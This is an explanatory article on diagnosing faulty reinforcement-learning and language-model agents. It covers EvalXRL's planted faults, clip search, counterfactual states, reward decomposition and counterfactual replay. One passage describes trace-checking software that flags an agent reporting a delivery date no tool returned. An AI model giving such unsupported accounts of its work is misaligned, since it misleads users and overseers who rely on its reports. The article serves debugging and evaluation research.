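EvalXRL is a benchmark in which a coding agent has to repair a faulty agent. One planned fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, used by an agent that controls a data centre's cooling. If that agent has learned to turn on the cooling at 27°C, it will do so when the room is really at 22°C.

The results of a query depend on which temperature the predicates use. If they use the sensor reading, a search for moments when the cooling comes on returns only clips of rooms labelled "hot", and nothing looks wrong. If they use the simulator's true temperature, the clips show the agent cooling a room that is already cool. The user still couldn't tell from these clips why the agent does this, since an agent whose reward put too much weight on avoiding overheating might behave the same way.

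Software that looks for identical labels followed by different actions would miss this fault, because the agent always turns on the cooling at 22°C and a predicate for that temperature would predict its behaviour perfectly. Storing both temperatures and adding a predicate for "the reading is wrong" would let the developer label the fault, but the predicate would be true in every frame, so there would be no fault-free clips for comparison. The developer has to correct the sensor and run the agent again. If the cooling now comes on at 27°C, the sensor was the cause.

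Some causes of failure don't appear in any recorded frame. Rachum and colleagues also plan to test a cooling agent that was trained on summer weather and has to work in winter, with no bug in the code. A predicate could describe the cold weather, but the recordings don't contain the weather the agent was trained on.

### Causes that lie before the clip

In the ASQ-IT study, the agent seems to have kept following the faulty policy after the trigger occurred, since Amitai and colleagues don't describe a switch back. A clip that begins after the switch would therefore show the fault without its trigger.

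For example, one of the study's two cars heads for the top lane after it has been in lane 4 and below another car. A user who notices the move to the top lane might search for clips that start in lane 3 and end in lane 1. Because ASQ-IT returns the shortest matches, each clip begins in the car's last frame in lane 3, after it has left lane 4. The user could watch dozens of these clips without seeing what triggered the move.

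The simulator's state doesn't record which policy is in control, so two identical states can lead to different behaviour, and better predicates for positions and speeds wouldn't solve this. The same problem can occur with an ordinary trained agent if its network has a memory of earlier frames.

There are at least three ways to find such a cause:

- The tool can play each episode from the beginning, or at least show the seconds before the first sign of trouble.
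- The expert can write a predicate about the past, such as "the agent has already been in lane 4 and below another car". The code goes through the episode in order and keeps the label on from the first time this happens. The expert has to suspect the right condition beforehand.
- A developer can restart the agent, with its memory cleared, from the first state of a faulty clip. If it drives normally in repeated runs, the fault in the recording probably depended on something outside the stored state.

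The restart doesn't identify the earlier event, but it shows that there is one to look for.

### Looking only for confirmation

A search tool can make these problems worse, because users decide which clips to see and may choose the ones that agree with them. Suppose the real trigger is lane 2 and above another car, but a user believes that "above" is enough. She could test her belief with any of three queries, with very different results in the example of the 100 clips:

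| Query | Share of clips that seem to confirm her belief |
|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | 100% |
| Above, in any lane | 80% |
| Lane 1 or 3, and above | 0% |

Someone who first notices a fault in lane 2 will naturally search for more examples of it in lane 2, but that search can't disprove the idea that the lane is the cause.

In one clear case from the study, a participant's confidence rose although their answer was only partly right. The published counts suggest there were others. According to Amitai and colleagues, seven of the 13 participants confirmed a hypothesis during the verification task. Five of these seven then gave a final answer that was only partly right, two with ASQ-IT and three with HIGHLIGHTS. The counts may not be entirely reliable, because they list participant A3 as having rejected both of their original hypotheses, although one of them was A3's final answer.

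A3 left the last option in the elimination task untested, which did no harm because only one option could be right. But a real agent may have several triggers, and a developer who stops after finding the first would miss the others.

Participants had some protection against this bias, since the researchers asked them beforehand how they would test each hypothesis. A tool could also run the opposite query automatically. A user who asked for "above, in lane 2" would get two matching clips and two in which the agent is above another car in a different lane. Rachum and colleagues mention after-action review for AI, a 2021 procedure by Jonathan Dodge and others that treats assessing an agent as an attempt to disprove one's own beliefs about it.

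### One symptom, several training errors

Suppose a user has avoided all these problems and knows exactly what the agent does and when. Several training errors could still produce that behaviour. EvalXRL's list of planned faults includes a good example, set in Treasure Grid, a small world of 6 × 6 squares. A large treasure is worth 10 points, a small one is worth 1, and falling into a pit costs 5. Three of the faults are:

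- Clipped rewards: the training code cuts every reward down to a fixed maximum, so both treasures count the same.
- A discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The discount factor is a number that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it.
- A large treasure worth 1.5 points instead of 10.

All three faults can make an agent collect small treasures instead of a large one. Suppose the large treasure is six steps away, and the agent could instead collect a small one after two, four and six steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99⁶ = 9.41, and the small ones are worth 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ = 2.88 in total. The table gives the values with each fault, assuming that clipping limits rewards to 1.

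| Fault | Large treasure | Three small treasures | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.41 | 2.88 | Large |
| Clipped rewards | 0.94 | 2.88 | Small |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.099 | Small |
| Large treasure worth 1.5 | 1.41 | 2.88 | Small |

In this situation, clips of the three faulty agents would look the same. Rachum and colleagues list a fourth fault with a similar effect, a per-step penalty that encourages the agent to stay near small treasures.

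The choice of starting position can narrow down the possible causes. If the developer puts the agent two steps from a large treasure and two steps from a small one, the agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer either. The other two should still choose the large one. Telling those two apart would take more tests of this kind or access to the training code. With the code, the developer can correct one setting at a time and retrain the agent. Six runs for each of the three settings, to allow for chance variation, would mean 18 training runs.

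Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the developer has found the cause. Suppose the discount factor is wrong, but the developer sees clips of the agent ignoring the large treasure and decides that its reward is too low. Raising the reward from 10 to 100 raises its discounted value to 100 × 0.3⁶ = 0.073, which is still less than the 0.099 for the small treasures, so the agent still ignores it. Raising the reward to 200 gives 0.146, and the agent goes for the large treasure. The score improves and the developer concludes that the reward was the cause, but the discount factor is still wrong and may cause failures elsewhere.

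Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one combination of fault and explanation method, the coding agent will repair the faulty agent less well than it would with no explanation. They think this will happen when a method confidently reports a "true-but-not-causal symptom" that leads the coding agent away from the actual fault. Clips can easily fit this description, because the events they show really happened but may not have caused the failure. The prediction has not yet been tested. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which misleading explanations manipulated people's trust, and a 2026 benchmark in which tools that did well by themselves often failed to help an AI investigator. Neither involved repairing a reinforcement learning agent.

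### Changing the start and running the agent again

The most direct way to test a suspected trigger is to change one thing in the first state of a faulty clip and let the agent drive on from there. In an invented example, the original state has the agent in lane 2 and another car next to it in lane 3. The developer runs each version 20 times because the other cars behave partly at random.

| Change to the starting state | Runs with the fault |
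|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Remove the car in lane 3 | 0 of 20 |
| Move both cars down one lane | 0 of 20 |
| Make the other car 5 m/s slower | 20 of 20 |
| Remove most of the other traffic | 20 of 20 |

The second and third rows show that both the neighbouring car and the lane matter. The last row rules out heavy traffic as the cause. If the agent never entered lane 2 on a quiet road, counting clips could not rule this out, but the developer can test it by creating that situation.

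Changing only one thing is hard, however. Moving both cars down a lane also puts the agent closer to the edge of the road and may place it behind a different car. The developer should therefore try several ways of taking the agent out of lane 2, such as moving both cars up. Some changes produce states that would never occur in normal driving, and a fault that appears only in those states may not matter. The result applies to one starting state, so the developer has to repeat the test with others.

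The same approach can help find the feature. The developer could shift the road and every car sideways by a metre. The agent would still be in lane 2, but its y-value would be 5. If the fault disappeared, the network would seem to be responding to the y-value.

Unlike ASQ-IT, these tests require a simulator that can start from a chosen state. The developer must be able to run the policy but doesn't need access to its internals. The tests don't show why training produced the policy.

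### Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

In the tests above, the developer has to think of each change. To generate a *counterfactual state*, the user instead picks a moment and a different action, and software looks for a small change to the state that would make the agent take that action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. In the altered image, one enemy is missing, and the agent would move right.

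The method works roughly as follows:

1. One network compresses the image into a list of numbers that contains as little information as possible about the agent's choice of action.
2. The software adjusts the agent's own internal representation of the image until the other action becomes more likely.
3. Another network combines the two into a new image.

Olson and colleagues tested it with 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning. They trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and then said which agent had a faulty sensor and which of four objects it couldn't see. They answered again after examining 20 explanations, ten for each agent.

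Half of the participants saw generated images, and the other half saw real frames from a recording of 25 million steps. To choose each real frame, the software searched the recording for frames in which the agent had acted differently than in the current one, and picked the most similar according to the agent's internal representation.

| | Generated images | Recorded frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent before the explanations | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
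| Picked the faulty agent after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Named the fault after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in the group shown generated images had identified the fault from the videos alone. In those images, the faulty agent's ship never moved, even when other things changed, which suggested that the ship's position made no difference to the agent.

The result for recorded frames is more relevant to a tool that searches recordings. Even with 25 million steps to search, there was often no close match, so the software returned frames that differed in many ways at once, such as having far more enemies. Participants couldn't tell which difference mattered. Their choice of agent got worse, although the drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance. This is weak evidence for Rachum and colleagues' prediction, since all of those frames were genuine.

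The paper states in one passage that both groups improved significantly, which contradicts its figures for the recorded frames. Still, the gap between 27 and 14 correct answers at the end is too large to plausibly be chance. Participants also saw a chart of their own earlier answers before the final question, and some said it influenced them most. Both groups saw such a chart, so it can't explain the difference between them.

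The method needs access to the policy network's internals. The review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few other methods for reinforcement learning agents. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, is model-agnostic, so it doesn't need that access. Generated images can also contain mistakes. In Olson and colleagues' examples, small objects such as shots sometimes vanish, and one image from the game Seaquest contains two submarines instead of one. A developer can check an image by feeding it back to the agent to see whether the action changes.

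A counterfactual state explains a single decision, not a whole manoeuvre. It can also show that the policy ignores the ship, but not whether the cause is a broken input or poor training.

### Comparing the outcomes of different actions

A developer can also keep the state the same and change the action. The simulator forces the agent to take a different action for one step, then lets it continue, and the user compares the two outcomes. This method can be combined with *reward decomposition*, which splits the agent's expected reward into parts such as speed and collisions. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amitai, Septon and Amir in which the combination worked better than either method alone.

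An invented example shows how the two fit together. The agent steers towards a car in the next lane, and its expected rewards are:

| Action | Speed | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the car | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Stay in lane | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The developer runs the simulator 20 times from this state with each action. The agent crashes in 18 of the runs where it steers and in none where it stays in lane. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points, the agent should expect to lose about 45 by steering, so its estimate of −1 is badly wrong. The agent may have had too little training in this situation. If the penalty is only 1 point, the estimate is about right, and the designer has set the penalty too low.

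This method comes closer to identifying the training error than any set of clips could. It requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state and an agent that estimates each part of the reward separately. The separate estimates usually have to be set up before training. The method still doesn't show why an estimate is wrong.

### Defining a cause within a recorded trace

Verification researchers face a related problem. When their software finds a trace that breaks a rule, an engineer has to work out which part of the trace caused the violation. Amitai and colleagues mention several tools that help, including those in *Explaining counterexamples using causality*, by Ilan Beer and others (2012), and in work by Coenen and others (2022).

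Under a simple definition, a label is a cause if changing it would make the trace obey the rule. Take the ten-step highway trace from earlier sections and the rule `G ¬(lane-2 ∧ behind)`, which means that the agent is never behind a car in lane 2. The trace breaks this rule only at step 4. Removing either "behind" or "lane-2" from that step would make the trace obey the rule, so each of them is a cause. No label at any other step is a cause.

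The simple definition fails when a trace breaks a rule more than once. The agent has a car ahead at steps 2, 3, 4 and 8, so the trace breaks the rule `G ¬behind` four times. Changing any one of these labels leaves three violations, so none of them is a cause under this definition. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions that deal with such cases by allowing other changes first. If the labels at steps 3, 4 and 8 were already changed, changing the one at step 2 would make the trace obey the rule, so the label at step 2 counts as a cause.

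This kind of analysis needs only a formula and a labelled trace, and it edits the labels without rerunning the agent. If there had been no car ahead at step 4, the agent might have stayed in lane 2, and steps 5 to 10 would have been different. The analysis explains why the recording breaks the rule, but explaining why the agent drove as it did would require a simulator or a model of the agent and the traffic.

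### Replaying the runs of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have the same choice between studying a recorded run and rerunning it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use only the record, so their software works with many kinds of agent. The software divides the user's request into separate requirements and checks at each step whether the agent treats a requirement as settled and whether the record contains evidence for it. For example, if an agent reports a delivery date that no tool returned, the software can flag the mismatch. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch doesn't by itself show that a tool failed or that the agent's information was wrong.

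*Counterfactual replay* tests the effect of an event directly. The developer rewinds the run, removes or alters one message or tool result, and lets the agents continue. Testing every event in a 200-event run, with three possible changes to each, would take 600 replays even if each change were tried only once.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a model to predict which events are worth replaying. They measured the effects of removing events from a large collection of runs, then trained the model to predict these effects from 13 features, such as an event's position in the network of messages. On kinds of run left out of its training, the model's top five included 93% of the events that replay had ranked highest, compared with 73% for a simpler model. The prediction requires no replays, but a developer still has to replay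 an event to find out whether it mattered in a particular run.

Replay can also miss causes. If two messages contain the same wrong price, removing either one leaves the other, and the final answer stays wrong. Each message then seems to have no effect, just as no single label caused the violation of `G ¬behind`. Cha and colleagues point out that a measured effect depends on the change and outcome chosen, so it isn't an absolute measure of causal importance.

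In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who complained that logs show symptoms such as failed commands but not how they depend on earlier steps. The researchers then built VibeTrace, which displays a run as a series of linked steps. A user can return to a step, correct the agent and let it continue from there without losing the earlier work.

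If the new run succeeds, the correction may be the reason, but the agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt without it. Running the agent several times from the same step, with and without the correction, would show whether the correction makes success more likely. Even a correction that reliably works may only make up for an earlier mistake.

All these replays require a saved copy of everything the agent could see and change at the chosen step, including its files and earlier messages. Actions outside the computer are harder to undo. If the agent has sent an email or paid a refund, the developer needs a simulated email or payment service, and the results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real service.
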